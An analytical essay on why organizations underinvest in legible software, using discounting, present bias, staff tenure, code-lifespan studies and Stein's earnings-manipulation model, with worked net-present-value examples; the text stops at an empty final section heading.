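# Why organizations underinvest in legible software even when it pays over a system's lifetime

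## What legibility costs, what it returns, and who decides

Legible software is software that a competent person who did not build it can understand, explain and change. Writing it takes developers extra time, but it saves time later, when other people can repair or extend the system in hours instead of days. Over a system's lifetime, the time saved may be several times the time spent. Even so, organizations often release code with cryptic names, thin tests and no record of the reasons for its design, and then work around it for years.

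The premise here is that making software legible saves more than it costs over a system's lifetime. Nobody has shown that this holds for all software, and it plainly doesn't for some, such as a script that runs once and needs no design notes. A later section covers the serious argument that organizations already spend about the right amount. If the premise holds and organizations still don't do the work, the cause must be how the costs and savings are distributed over time and between people, or how well anyone can see them.

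### What the effort buys

Legibility is how easily a competent person who did not build a system can work out what it does, why, and how to change it safely. Much of it comes from clear names and structure. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) describe the usual marks of clean code: small functions with one purpose each, descriptive function names, steps that are easy to follow, and little dead or duplicated code. In their example, a function called `normalize_query` is easier to find than one called `_xfm_q2`.

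Organizations can also pay for tests, which are small programs that run the main program and compare the result with the expected one. A newcomer can read them to learn what the system must do and run them to find out within minutes whether a change has broken it. Design notes record the reasons for a choice and the alternatives the builders rejected, which code and tests usually leave out. Organizations can pay for review as well, in which a second person reads new code before it is added to the system. The reviewer is the first person other than the author to read the code, and any confusing passages are still easy to fix at that stage.

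Legibility is separate from correctness. Trivedi and Schmitt, who work for the code-analysis company SonarSource, built six pairs of code repositories to separate the two. The two versions in each pair behaved the same externally, as far as their tests could establish, but differed in how many rule violations the company's analyser found. In one pair, the clean version had 94 violations and the messy version had 2,825, each in roughly 130,000 lines of code. A clear program can also be incorrect. It may compute the wrong tax, for example, though its clarity makes the mistake easier to find.

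Code is now read by AI coding agents as well as people. These programs take a written instruction, then read, edit and test code largely on their own. Human legibility is how easily people can understand code, and agent legibility is how easily these agents can work with it. The two overlap. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, had AI models restructure 5,000 Python files and found that the models more often preserved a program's behaviour when the code scored well on CodeHealth, a measure calibrated for human readers. (CodeScene, which employs two of the researchers, has a commercial interest in the measure.) In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the agent, Claude Code, passed as many tests on messy code as on clean code. On clean code, however, it processed 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that such models read and write, and returned to files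 it had already edited 34% less often. The experiment used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

What makes software legible to people overlaps with what makes it legible to agents, but the two are not the same. At OpenAI, a small team spent five months building a product of about a million lines, all written by the company's agent, Codex. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that the team organized the repository primarily for Codex to read and accepted code that did not match human stylistic preferences. Evidence also suggests that familiar measures of maintainability miss something that matters to agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how well four leading agents built on code written by other agents and by people. They resolved tasks at a rate up to 13.1% lower on agent code, and many traditional maintainability measures did not explain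 the difference. Here, "legibility" on its own means legibility to people.

### Debt, upkeep and the value of a later saving

Upkeep is all the work on a system after its first release, including repairing it, adapting it to new conditions, extending it and explaining it to people. Legibility is useful during upkeep, so it has no benefit in a system that nobody ever changes or needs to understand.

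The opposite of this investment is best known as technical debt, meaning design or code that is quick to produce now but makes later changes harder. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in 1992, in a report on a piece of financial software. He argued that releasing immature code is like borrowing. It speeds up the work and does little harm if the team soon rewrites the code, but until then every minute lost to the unfinished parts is interest.

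Technical debt is broader than poor legibility. Jaspan and Green (2023), in *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt*, asked engineers at Google what they meant by the term and refined the list of answers until fewer than 2% of respondents chose "other", ending with ten categories. Missing documentation, poor tests and badly designed code are fairly directly failures of legibility. A team's lack of expertise after staff have left is also one, though less directly, since the knowledge left with them and the code did not replace it. Other categories have little to do with reading. Even a perfectly clear Python 2 program becomes debt when the organization requires Python 3. Jaspan and Green also stress that taking on debt deliberately and prudently can be the correct engineering choice, so debt alone does not prove a mistake.

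Choices about debt and legibility set a cost at one time against a benefit at another. Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, note that formal models for such choices often apply a fixed financial interest rate to find what a future outcome is worth today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which a later saving is marked down against an equal saving now. At a rate of 10% a year, a working day saved twelve months from now counts as 1/1.10, or about 0.91 of a day today. Adding up all the future savings, each reduced in this way, and subtracting the cost gives the net present value. For a cost C paid today, a saving s at the end of every month for n months and a yearly discount rate r, it is:

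NPV = −C + s/(1+r)^(1/12) + s/(1+r)^(2/12) + … + s/(1+r)^(n/12)

A positive result means the investment is worth making at that rate. Many firms also look at the payback period, the time until the savings equal the cost. It is easier to calculate but leaves out everything after that point.

### A shared example

Suppose a developer is writing a module, a self-contained part of a larger system. Ten extra person-days would make it legible. That time would cover better names, a sensible division into functions, tests, two pages of design notes and a colleague's review of it all. The work would save one person-day of maintenance a month for 36 months, after which the organization replaces the module.

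With no discounting, the organization spends ten days and saves 36 over three years, for a net gain of 26 days. It recovers the initial ten days after ten months. In terms of debt, a developer who skips the work borrows ten days and pays one day of interest every month for three years without reducing the loan.

The numbers are invented and chosen for easy arithmetic, but they leave a wide margin for error. The organization would break even if the module lasted only ten months, or if it lasted the full three years but saved only a little over two hours a month. Each cause discussed below changes only one number, such as the discount rate or the number of months the person deciding will stay to benefit. This shows how large a change it takes to turn a gain of 26 days into a loss.

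### How much time poor code costs

Real figures are harder to get because nobody can watch the same team do the same work on a cleaner version of the same system, so researchers mostly ask developers. For *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt* (2019), Besker, Martini and Bosch surveyed 43 developers at six companies twice a week for seven weeks in the autumn of 2016. Each time, the developers estimated the share of their working time since the last survey that they had wasted because of technical debt. The average was 23.1% and the median about 17%, but six developers reported losing more than half their time. Company averages ranged from 18.1% to 51.5%.

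The short interval strengthens this design because people had to recall only about three days, not a whole year. A second round with 47 developers at a German company gave an average of 28.5%, although it covered only each person's main task. However, the figures are the developers' own estimates, the researchers recruited the original companies from their network of industrial partners, and two thirds of the original respondents worked on embedded systems, the software inside machines and devices. The question also covered every kind of technical debt, including poor architecture and infrastructure, so the loss from illegible code alone must be smaller.

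In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 1,149 respondents questioned in October 2025 spent on average 24% of the working week on "toil", or work that holds developers up or frustrates them. Asked for their biggest sources of toil, 32% named debugging old or poorly documented code, and 23% named finding information or understanding existing systems. Toil is an even wider category than technical debt and includes correcting code that AI tools have written. All the respondents had used AI at work in the past year, and Sonar sells tools for checking code. The 24% is close to the earlier survey's 23%, but this is weak confirmation because the two surveys measured different things.

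Neither survey measured a return on investment. Some of the time would have been lost no matter how much anyone had spent, and one developer told Besker and colleagues that wasting 25% seemed a natural part of looking after old code. The figures still help to judge the size of the saving in the example. In a month of 21 working days, 23% is nearly five days. Saving one day a month on one module would be a substantial part of that, but not an absurd one if the developer works on the module regularly.

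### Who pays and who receives

Within an organization, particular people write a module under instructions from other people. Five parties have a stake in the ten days. The author writes the module and a maintainer later looks after it, though they may be the same person. A manager sets the team's deadlines and judges its work. An executive divides money and staff among many teams. The owner, who may be a founder, shareholders or the public, bears the total cost and keeps whatever is left over.

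The author makes most of the decisions that determine legibility, in hundreds of small choices about names and structure that few others look at, and is rarely praised for getting them right. *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020) summarizes interviews and a survey by Ghanbari and colleagues in which developers reported that they were not criticized for adding debt and felt that their companies did too little to reward dealing with it promptly. The manager decides whether the schedule has room for ten more days, often with less information than the author. The managers whom Besker and colleagues interviewed were much less aware than their developers of how much time debt consumed.

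| Party | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Ten days of effort, and a later finish | Little, unless the author also maintains the module |
| Later maintainer | Nothing | One day a month, for as long as the maintainer has the job |
| Manager | Ten days of the team's output before the current deadline | One day a month of extra capacity, while the team keeps the module and the manager keeps the team |
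| Executive | A slightly later release | Lower upkeep costs in later budgets, spread thinly over many systems |
| Owner | Ten days' wages | 36 days' wages, a gain of 26 |

The rows can't be added together because they count the same 36 days three times, as the maintainer's time, the team's capacity and money. Only the owner's row includes the whole cost and the whole benefit, and owners seldom have any say in how someone writes a module.

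A decision-maker's private return on an investment is the part of its benefit that reaches them. An author who hands over the module on the day of release would do ten days of work for a private return of zero, although the organization would gain 26 days. Economists call it a split incentive when one party makes an investment and another receives the benefit. An author who keeps the module for all 36 months, and benefits from the time saved, weighs the same work against the same savings as the owner. Even this author has to wait ten months to recover the ten days, and may value a day saved next year less than a day lost this week.

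## Costs now, savings later: how far discounting explains it

An author who keeps the module for all three years spends the ten days and also gets the savings, only later. If that delay alone made the ten days not worth spending, it would explain the underinvestment, with little need to look for other causes.

When the saving is the same every month, the long sum for net present value shortens to one expression:

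NPV = −C + s × [1 − (1+r)^(−n/12)] / [(1+r)^(1/12) − 1]

In the shared example, C is 10 days, s is one day and n is 36. At a yearly rate r of 10%, the top of the fraction is 0.249 and the bottom, the equivalent monthly rate, is 0.00797. The savings are therefore worth 31.2 days today, and subtracting C leaves a gain of about 21 days.

| Discount rate per year | Value today of the 36 days saved | Gain after the ten days' cost |
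|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| 10% | 31.2 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 20.5 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 4.7 |
| 200% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At a discount rate of 100% a year, a day saved a year from now counts as half a day today, and a day saved at the end of the third year counts as an eighth. The work still gains almost five days. The gain disappears only near a rate of 200%, where a day saved a year from now counts as a third of a day today.

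This result depends on the savings starting in the first month. Suppose instead that nobody touches the module for two years, and the work then saves a day a month for the next three years. At a 10% discount rate the gain is still nearly 16 days, but at 50% the work makes a small loss. Discounting matters much more for code that will go unread for years than for code that people change every month.

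### The rates that firms use

A hurdle rate is the return a firm demands from a new investment. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected these rates from conference calls, where managers of listed companies regularly answer analysts' questions. They and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021 and recorded a rate only when a manager stated it explicitly. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit gave its hurdle rate as 15% and its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders require, as 9 or 9.5%.

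Across 1,284 firms, the average hurdle rate was 15.7%, close to the averages in earlier surveys of managers, and 90% of the observations were between 8% and 27.5%. The firms estimated their own cost of capital at only 8.4% on average. Part of the gap arises because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's accounts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for them. Where Gormsen and Huber could be sure a firm had counted all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%.

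That still leaves a gap of about three percentage points. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a later summary of the two economists' work, gives the same average. It adds that most firms change their discount rate less than once in five years, although most revise their estimate of the cost of capital every year. Firms therefore demand higher returns than finance textbooks recommend, and they keep demanding them when capital becomes cheaper. When the gap between a firm's hurdle rate and its cost of capital widens by one percentage point, its investment rate over the next year is 0.8 points lower.

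A higher hurdle rate affects the shared example very little. The ten days of work still bring a gain of 19 at 15.7% and 15 at 27.5%. Raising the hurdle from 8.4% to 15.7% would change the decision only for much weaker improvements. Assuming an eight-hour day, ten days of work break even if they save about 2.5 hours a month at the lower rate, or about 2.8 at the higher rate. The firm's extra caution rules out only improvements that save between those two amounts.

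Also, senior executives at large companies set these rates for formal investment decisions, such as whether to build a new store or plant. Hardly anyone uses the same procedure to decide whether to spend ten days of a developer's time, and smaller decisions like that may face a stricter test.

### What manufacturers accepted and refused

Energy-saving projects in factories are a closer parallel to small investments with quick returns. Since 1976 the US Department of Energy has paid university teams to visit small and medium-sized manufacturing plants, at no charge to the plant, and recommend ways to save energy. The teams estimate each project's cost and savings, and call some months later to ask what the plant has done. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 of these recommendations to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000.

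The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to save about $5,600 a year. The average payback period was 1.29 years. Plants adopted 53% of the projects and turned down the rest, even though they had received the figures free.

Anderson and Newell estimated how quick a return each plant required by looking at plants that had accepted some projects and refused others. They set each plant's cutoff at the midpoint between the longest payback it had accepted and the shortest it had refused. The median cutoff was 1.2 years, and 79% of plants had one below two years. These cutoffs do not seem to be an accident of the method, since 85% of firms in an earlier survey of plants that had received these audits said they found paybacks of more than two years unattractive.

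For equipment that lasts ten years, a cutoff of 1.2 years implies a discount rate of about 80%, five times the average hurdle in the conference calls. This assumes the auditors estimated the savings correctly, which some economists doubt. The shared example pays back in ten months, so it would meet the median plant's cutoff of about fourteen. The rates are closer than the table suggests, because Anderson and Newell's formula treats each year's savings as arriving at the end of the year. By that formula, the shared example breaks even at a discount rate of about 106%, not 200%. That is still above the median plant's 80% hurdle, but a stricter plant would refuse it.

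The same data also contain refusals that no discount rate can explain. As the payback period approached zero, the estimated chance of adoption rose only to about 70%. The quickest projects in the sample repaid their cost in about nine days, and even a manager with an extreme dislike of waiting should accept those. The length of the wait had a fairly weak effect on decisions, since plants still adopted around 30% of projects with a payback period of nine years.

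Plants also reacted more to costs than to savings. A 10% higher cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher savings raised it by 0.6. Discounting alone would not produce this difference. If a manager values all future savings at half their size, a 10% increase in savings still raises their value by 10%. Anderson and Newell suggest that managers may concentrate on the initial outlay or distrust uncertain future savings, or that the estimates may be inaccurate. Large outlays also tended to need approval from higher up.

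The plants gave mixed reasons for refusing projects. Among refusals with a recorded reason, about 5% cited an "unsuitable return on investment". Roughly 7% cited high initial cost, 7% cash-flow limits, and 7% a lack of staff to analyse or carry out the project. The most common answer, at 27%, was that the plant was "still considering" the project. Many of these answers are too vague to classify, but a shortage of staff or cash is a different problem from impatience, and a development team with a full schedule faces a similar shortage.

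### How many days developers ask for

Developers may be less patient than their employers. Becker and colleagues tested this with 33 developers at two large software companies in Greece. One builds systems for banks, government and education, and the other builds simulation software. Their products typically last more than ten years, so both companies were familiar with long-term maintenance.

The developers imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule, with a week to spend. They could spend five person-days either building a feature planned for the next round of work or integrating a library, a package of ready-made code. The library would add no new function but had a 60% chance of saving a certain number of days "over the duration of the project". Each developer filled in the smallest number of days that would make them prefer the library. They answered first for a one-year project,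 and then for projects of one, two, three, four, five and ten years.

The library is like legible code in that users would see nothing new and the benefit would come during maintenance. Because it has a 60% chance of success, it must save 8.3 days when it works to recover the five days on average. A developer who was indifferent to timing and risk would write 8.3 for every project length.

The answers ranged from 1 day to 80. Most developers asked for more days on longer projects, though three at the larger group's company gave the same number for every project length. Becker and colleagues converted the answers into yearly rates by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between two answers and dividing it by the difference in project length in years. If a developer asks for 10 days on a one-year project and 20 on a two-year project, the ratio is 2, its logarithm is 0.69, and the rate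 is 69%.

*Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering* (Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median discount rate in this first study was about 70% for a shift from one year to two, and roughly 40% for a shift from four years to five. These rates are compounded continuously, so 70% means that the required saving doubles in a year. This is equivalent to a rate of about 100% in the table above, at which the shared example still gains almost five days. Even if the figures measure impatience accurately, the median developer in the study should accept the ten days.

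The study's rates probably don't measure discounting accurately. The savings arrive throughout the project, so a longer project extends both the wait and the period over which the library is useful. One developer explained that the library had to give back the five days it took, plus the five days for the feature, "at least over every year". Anyone who follows that rule asks for 10 days on a one-year project, 20 on a two-year project and 100 on a ten-year project. The study's formula gives a rate of 69% when it compares the one-year and two-year answers, and 26% when it compares the one-year and ten-year answers. Expecting a fixed return each year is therefore enough to produce the study's main pattern, a high rate that falls over time.

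The questionnaire's wording can also hide impatience. If the savings come evenly, their average delay is half the project's length, so moving from a one-year to a two-year project adds only six months of waiting. The formula counts a full year, so it would understate the discount rate of a developer who really was discounting. Someone who discounted evenly spread savings at 10% a year would ask for about 9 days on the one-year project and 13 on the ten-year project. Doubling the demand between the first year and the second is a far larger increase, but the questionnaire can't separate impatience from a habit of thinking in days per year.

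A reanalysis of the individual answers adds to the doubt. *How much is a 1-hour investment today worth a year from now?* (2019), a post on the software-engineering data blog Shape of Code, includes plots for developers at the larger group's company. Some asked for less on longer projects, which is the opposite of discounting but makes sense if they expected the library to be useful for longer. The blogger also fitted two standard curves to the data, exponential discounting, in which value falls by the same proportion every year, and hyperbolic discounting, in which it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Both could fit, but he put little weight on either because the answers varied so much.

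### The larger replication

Fagerholm and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in the spring of 2019 with 129 people in 16 sets. Most were professionals in Switzerland, Romania, Greece, Germany, the United Kingdom and Brazil, and 13 were students. As before, people asked for more on longer projects, and the implied yearly rate fell as projects got longer. Their answers varied even more than in the first study, from 1 day to 700. The replication makes it much less likely that the first result was peculiar to two Greek firms. But it used the same question, so it has the same difficulty with savings spread over a project.

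Fagerholm and colleagues' new finding is that people with broader experience discounted less. Participants ticked which of seven kinds of work they had been responsible for, including requirements, architecture, testing, project management and maintenance, and more kinds counted as broader experience. To measure discounting, the researchers plotted how much of its first-year value the saving kept on longer projects and took the area under the curve. A person who does not discount at all asks for the same number of days on every project and scores 9, while a person who discounts heavily scores much less. The median was 2.46 for people with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for people with broad experience.

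Years of experience, age, training and how flexibly the person's team worked made no detectable difference. Fagerholm and colleagues suspect that people who have held several roles find it easier to imagine the later consequences of a choice, including those for colleagues. For example, a developer who has maintained other people's systems knows how much extra work an undocumented module will cause.

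The result is suggestive but far from settled. Only this one of the five background factors passed the usual statistical threshold, with a p-value of about 0.02. If none of the five mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The British and German participants also differed in other ways. The median score was 9 for the British and 2.43 for the Germans, who included 11 students who had probably held fewer roles. Giving developers more varied jobs might make them more patient, but the questionnaire did not test that.

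Fagerholm and colleagues also warn against treating the answers as errors, because the scenario has no correct solution. They point out that staff turnover, incentives and the division of work can make it reasonable to discount the future. If so, some answers that look impatient reflect an accurate judgement about who will still be there to benefit.

### Putting it off until next month

An ordinary discount rate treats a one-month wait the same whether it starts today or 20 months from now. Many people instead give special weight to what happens now and treat everything later as less important, whether it comes in one month or in thirty. Economists call this present bias. It can stop people from doing work they sincerely believe is worthwhile.

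Suppose the author gives every later cost and saving a weight of 0.7 and otherwise doesn't discount at all. The author can do the ten days of work today, plan it for next month, or drop it:

- Today: −10 + 0.7 × 36 = 15.2
- Next month: 0.7 × (−10 + 35) = 17.5
- Never: 0

Waiting a month loses one day of savings, because the organization still replaces the module at the end of the third year. But it also moves the ten days of work into the future, where they count as only seven. Next month therefore looks better than today, and the author postpones the work. A month later, the author values doing it at once at 14.5 days and waiting another month at 16.8, so the author postpones it again. This continues for about two years, until too little of the module's life remains for the work to be worth planning. Throughout the first 21 months, doing the work immediately would have been better than never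 doing it, even by the author's biased weighting.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin analysed this kind of delay in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). In their model, people who expect to behave better in future can postpone a worthwhile task repeatedly, while people who foresee their own present bias have a reason to act because they know that "next month" may mean much later. In the shared example, an author with that foresight might accept a delay of four months but not five, because after five months the work would be worth 14.7, less than the 15.2 from doing it today.

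A slight bias toward the present is enough to start the delay, although an ordinary discount rate of 100% is not. Each month, the author compares the relief of putting off ten days of work with the loss of one day's saving. The author postpones the work whenever the weight on later outcomes is below about 0.91, but would reject it outright only if that weight were below 0.28.

This makes present bias a better candidate explanation than plain discounting, but the two developer studies do not test it directly. Both options in the studies took five days of the same week, so nobody could avoid effort by choosing the feature. The falling yearly rates resemble those of present-biased people, but they can also come from the wording of the question, as the ten-days-a-year rule shows.

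Present bias also has an easy remedy, which is to set a rule before a project starts that no module is complete without tests, notes and a review. Even a biased author would agree to the rule then, because the effort and the savings both lie in the future. Once it is in force, the author can no longer put the work off until next month. An organization that saw the savings and wanted them could easily adopt such a rule. If it doesn't, the author's procrastination can't be the whole reason.

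### If the savings arrive within weeks

The ten-month payback in the shared example may be too pessimistic. In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), Martin Fowler, a programmer who writes about software design, argued that poor code slows developers down within a few weeks. On his account, teams that save time by neglecting internal quality (the qualities users cannot see, such as a clear structure, that make code easier to change) soon lose that time. His judgement rests on professional experience, not measurement, and it fits code under constant development better than a module that people seldom open.

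If he is right about such code, discounting hardly matters. Suppose one extra day of work saves a day every month for three years. The extra work would not be worthwhile only if the discount rate exceeded about 100% a month, or roughly 400,000% a year. No firm in the conference calls and no typical plant in the energy audits required a rate close to that.

Present bias also loses much of its force. With a weight of 0.7, the author gains by putting off a task for a month only if its payback period is longer than about 2.3 months, so work with a four-week payback period is better done today than next month. The author may still put off such work if it can be delayed a week at a time, because the limit is then 2.3 weeks. But an author who skipped it would usually notice the cost before the current project was over, and one who expected to bear that cost personally would have little reason to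 keep skipping it.

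## Short time in the job and pressure to show results

The calculations so far assumed that the author would still be there to benefit from every later saving. Many authors expect to move to another employer or team before all the savings arrive. However patient they are, a day saved after they leave is worth nothing to them.

Suppose the author does all of the module's upkeep and has the same chance, q, of leaving in any month. The average stay is then 1/q months, and the chance of still being there at the end of month k is (1−q)^k. The saving the author can expect over n months is:

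S = s × [(1−q) + (1−q)² + … + (1−q)^n] = s × (1−q) × [1 − (1−q)^n] / q

With an average stay of 24 months, q is 1/24 and the author expects to recover 18 of the 36 days, which is eight more than the ten days of work.

The chance of leaving acts like a discount rate because it reduces the value of later savings by the same proportion with each additional month. A one-in-24 chance each month is equivalent to a discount rate of 67% a year. If the author also discounts at an ordinary 10% a year, the combined rate is 83% (1.10 × 1.67 = 1.83), and the savings are worth 16 days.

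| Average stay | Equivalent discount rate per year | Days the author expects to recover | Gain after the ten days' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 22% | 26.8 | 16.8 |
| 36 months | 40% | 22.3 | 12.3 |
| 24 months | 67% | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 18 months | 99% | 14.8 | 4.8 |
| 12 months | 184% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 months | 311% | 7.9 | −2.1 |

The author breaks even with an average stay of about 11 months. Present bias raises that figure to about 17 months for an author who gives everything later a weight of 0.7. A contractor who knows the contract will end in six months would refuse the work, because it would take ten days and save the contractor only six. The organization would still gain 26 days from it, so the refusal is underinvestment.

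### How long people stay

In January 2024, US workers in computer and mathematical occupations had been with their employer for a median of 4.3 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median years of tenure with current employer*. The figure was 5.0 years in 2014 and 3.9 in 2020, although a change in how the agency classifies occupations makes the comparison inexact. For all workers, the median rose from 3.9 years in 2024 to 4.1 in 2026, according to the agency's *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026* (2026).

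These figures count years served so far, not completed stays. If the workforce is steady in size and everyone is equally likely to leave, the years still to come have the same distribution as the years already served. A median of 4.3 years then implies an average of 6.2 years still to come, and the author would expect to recover 28 of the 36 days. This is too optimistic for a recent recruit, since new staff tend to leave sooner than long-serving ones, but the typical stay is still far longer than 11 months.

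A developer can also leave a module without leaving the company. QualityInfo's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* points out that the official data measure time with an employer, not time in a role, so a manager's tenure includes any years before the promotion to management. Time in one team must be shorter than time with an employer, but the official figures do not show by how much. If developers changed teams every two years on average, as well as leaving the company at the rate above, a module's author would still expect to recover about 15 days. The work would stop being worthwhile only if developers changed teams about every 13 months or more often.

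### How long code lasts

Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, traced individual lines of code through the histories of 89 popular open-source projects, each with at least ten years of history and changes in at least 85% of weeks. They counted a line as dead when someone deleted it or changed anything in it except the spacing. Half the lines lasted more than 2.37 years in the median project, and more than 4.25 years in a quarter of the projects.

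In every project, a line became less likely to change as it aged. The researchers modeled this with a Weibull curve, a standard way to describe risks that rise or fall over time. On a curve with the median lifespan and shape from their study, about a fifth of lines change within three months and nearly a quarter remain unchanged for ten years. The author is probably still there for the early changes, but the oldest lines last longer than most jobs. Spinellis and colleagues recommend writing and documenting code clearly because it can last longer than a developer's involvement in a project and longer than anyone remembers why a line looks as it does.

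Legibility can stay useful for longer than a single line lasts, however, because changing a line is part of upkeep and clear code makes the change easier. The savings stop when the organization removes the module. In *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, Gurov (2026) came closer to measuring removal by separating deletions from edits and moves in 120 active TypeScript projects. More than half the lines survived to the end of the observation period. The lines that developers deleted had a median age of 95.7 days. The project histories ranged from six months to more than 13 years, so many of the surviving lines had existed for only a short time.

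Both studies selected active projects, and Spinellis and colleagues warn that their results do not apply to the many projects abandoned early. The Shape of Code blog post *source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020) goes further. It argues that most code has a short life, and that people believe otherwise because they think of the few programs that have stayed in use for many years.

If he is right, organizations have less reason to invest in legibility, but that does not mean they underinvest. A module can keep saving time for others after its author leaves, but it saves no time once the organization scraps it. If the organization scrapped modules at random after an average of less than 11 months, the ten days would be a loss for the owner as well as the author, and skipping them would be the right decision.

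### Borrowing from next year's results

A manager who plans to stay for many years may still give up later savings if other people judge the manager on current results. The economist Jeremy Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that this can happen even when those people understand exactly what the manager is doing.

In his model, a firm's natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Neither the manager nor investors can see the two parts separately. The manager does know one thing that investors don't, which is how much of this year's profit comes from "borrowing" against next year's. A firm can borrow in this sense by spending less on looking after its customers, for example, because investors cannot distinguish that spending from ordinary running costs. If b is the amount borrowed this year and c(b) is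 what it costs next year, investors see:

Reported earnings = natural earnings + b − (the cost of last year's borrowing)

The first dollar borrowed costs 1+r dollars next year, where r is the return shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the least profitable investments first. The firm is therefore worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

Investors use reported earnings to forecast future earnings. An extra dollar of earnings this year raises their forecast for every later year by α dollars, where α is near one if changes in earnings usually last and near zero if they are mostly luck. At a discount rate of r, these increases add α/r dollars to the value of the shares. If r is 10% and α is 0.2, the extra dollar adds two dollars.

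The manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at today's price and keeps the rest. Stein notes that π can also represent the risk of a takeover, a firm's need to raise money by selling new shares, or pay that depends on the share price. The manager continues to borrow until one more dollar brings as much benefit as it costs:

1 + πα/r = (1−π) × c′(b)/(1+r)

The left side is the extra dollar of earnings plus the gain on the shares sold today. The right side is next year's loss on the shares the manager keeps, in today's money, with c′(b) standing for next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. Rearranging gives Stein's condition:

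c′(b) = [(1+r)/(1−π)] × [1 + πα/r]

If a manager sells no shares, π is zero, so c′(b) equals 1+r and there is no borrowing. If the manager sells only a tenth of the shares, with r and α as before, c′(b) is about 1.47. The manager then refuses any hidden investment that returns less than about 47%, although shareholders would want every investment that returns more than 10%.

Investors estimate how much a manager in this position will borrow and subtract the effect from reported earnings, so the share price is right on average. But if the manager stopped borrowing, investors would not see the change. They would make the usual subtraction and conclude that the business had weakened. Both sides would be better off with no borrowing, but if investors expected none, the manager could raise the share price by starting again. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

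### The same trap in a development team

When an executive knows that shortcuts are common, that knowledge can make things worse for a manager who refuses to take them. Suppose an executive judges teams by how much they release each quarter. A team can produce 50 days' worth of new features if it also makes its code legible, or 60 if it skips that work. The executive knows that teams usually skip it and therefore subtracts 10 days from whatever each team releases. A team that skips the work gets credit for 50 days, while a team that does it gets credit for only 40. This example ignores the time that both teams lose to earlier shortcuts.

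Related work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, which Stein summarizes, suggests a remedy. When nobody else can see a manager's investment, its cost looks like a lack of effort, so managers need a stake in results for several periods, until the benefits appear. For a development team, that would mean judging the manager partly on how much upkeep a module needs a year or two after its release.

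The comparison with Stein's model is loose in several ways. An executive can read the code, require tests or ask another developer's opinion, while investors have no such access. Investors also value all of the firm's future earnings, which is why one extra dollar of profit can add two dollars to the share price. An executive deciding on next year's budget may give a good quarter much less weight. An executive who knows nothing about the shortcuts will also overrate the teams that take them, and explaining that takes no elaborate model.

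Managers in the model give up their least profitable investments first. The ten days in the shared example would be among the last they cut, because those days remain worthwhile up to a discount rate of about 200%. With the values of r and α used above, the manager's hurdle rate would reach that level only when π was about 0.37. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because Stein's borrowing comes due in a single year, whereas the cost of an illegible module is spread over three.

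### What executives give up

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. To do the same, 55% would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value, and 78% would give up some value to make earnings smoother. The executives were reporting what they would do, not what they had done, but people rarely exaggerate their willingness to harm their own company. Maintenance is also close to the kind of spending that legible software requires.

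Stein describes a firm whose way of reporting its spending may have changed how much it spent. From 1980, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices invested in small technology firms through a subsidiary. It left those firms' running losses out of its own profits until 1985, when a new accounting rule required it to include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while spending on research inside the company continued to grow. The pattern fits the theory, though one company's investments can fall for many other reasons.

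Cutting investment to improve results may not always be a bad sign. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2022; working paper revised June 2026) studies the aftermath of a 2003 scandal among US mutual funds. Savers withdrew money from the funds under investigation, which then had to sell shares in companies that had done nothing wrong. These sales put pressure on the companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to their business.

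Companies were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts by cutting research and development when these funds held more of their shares. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' ownership raised that likelihood by 16.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 11.2% in the sample. Among the more exposed companies, those that made such cuts had better share returns when they announced their earnings and over the following three years.

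Aghamolla and colleagues interpret the cuts as a signal. A healthy company with a temporary problem can give up some research to show investors that its profits are sound, which a company in lasting trouble would find harder to do. In Stein's model, however, investors learn nothing from the borrowing. The signaling company still invests less than it would if investors could see its true condition. A strong development team might likewise skip its design notes after a setback to show that it can still deliver on time, and then face more maintenance work later.

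The same paper also found evidence of ordinary short-termism. A 2004 rule forced some funds to report their holdings more often, and companies were more likely to meet their targets by cutting research when those funds held more of their shares. The size of the long-run damage is less certain. Aghamolla and colleagues note that there is limited large-scale evidence of big losses in company value, and that a 2022 study by Edmans, Fang and Huang found only modest losses.

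### Promotion for launches

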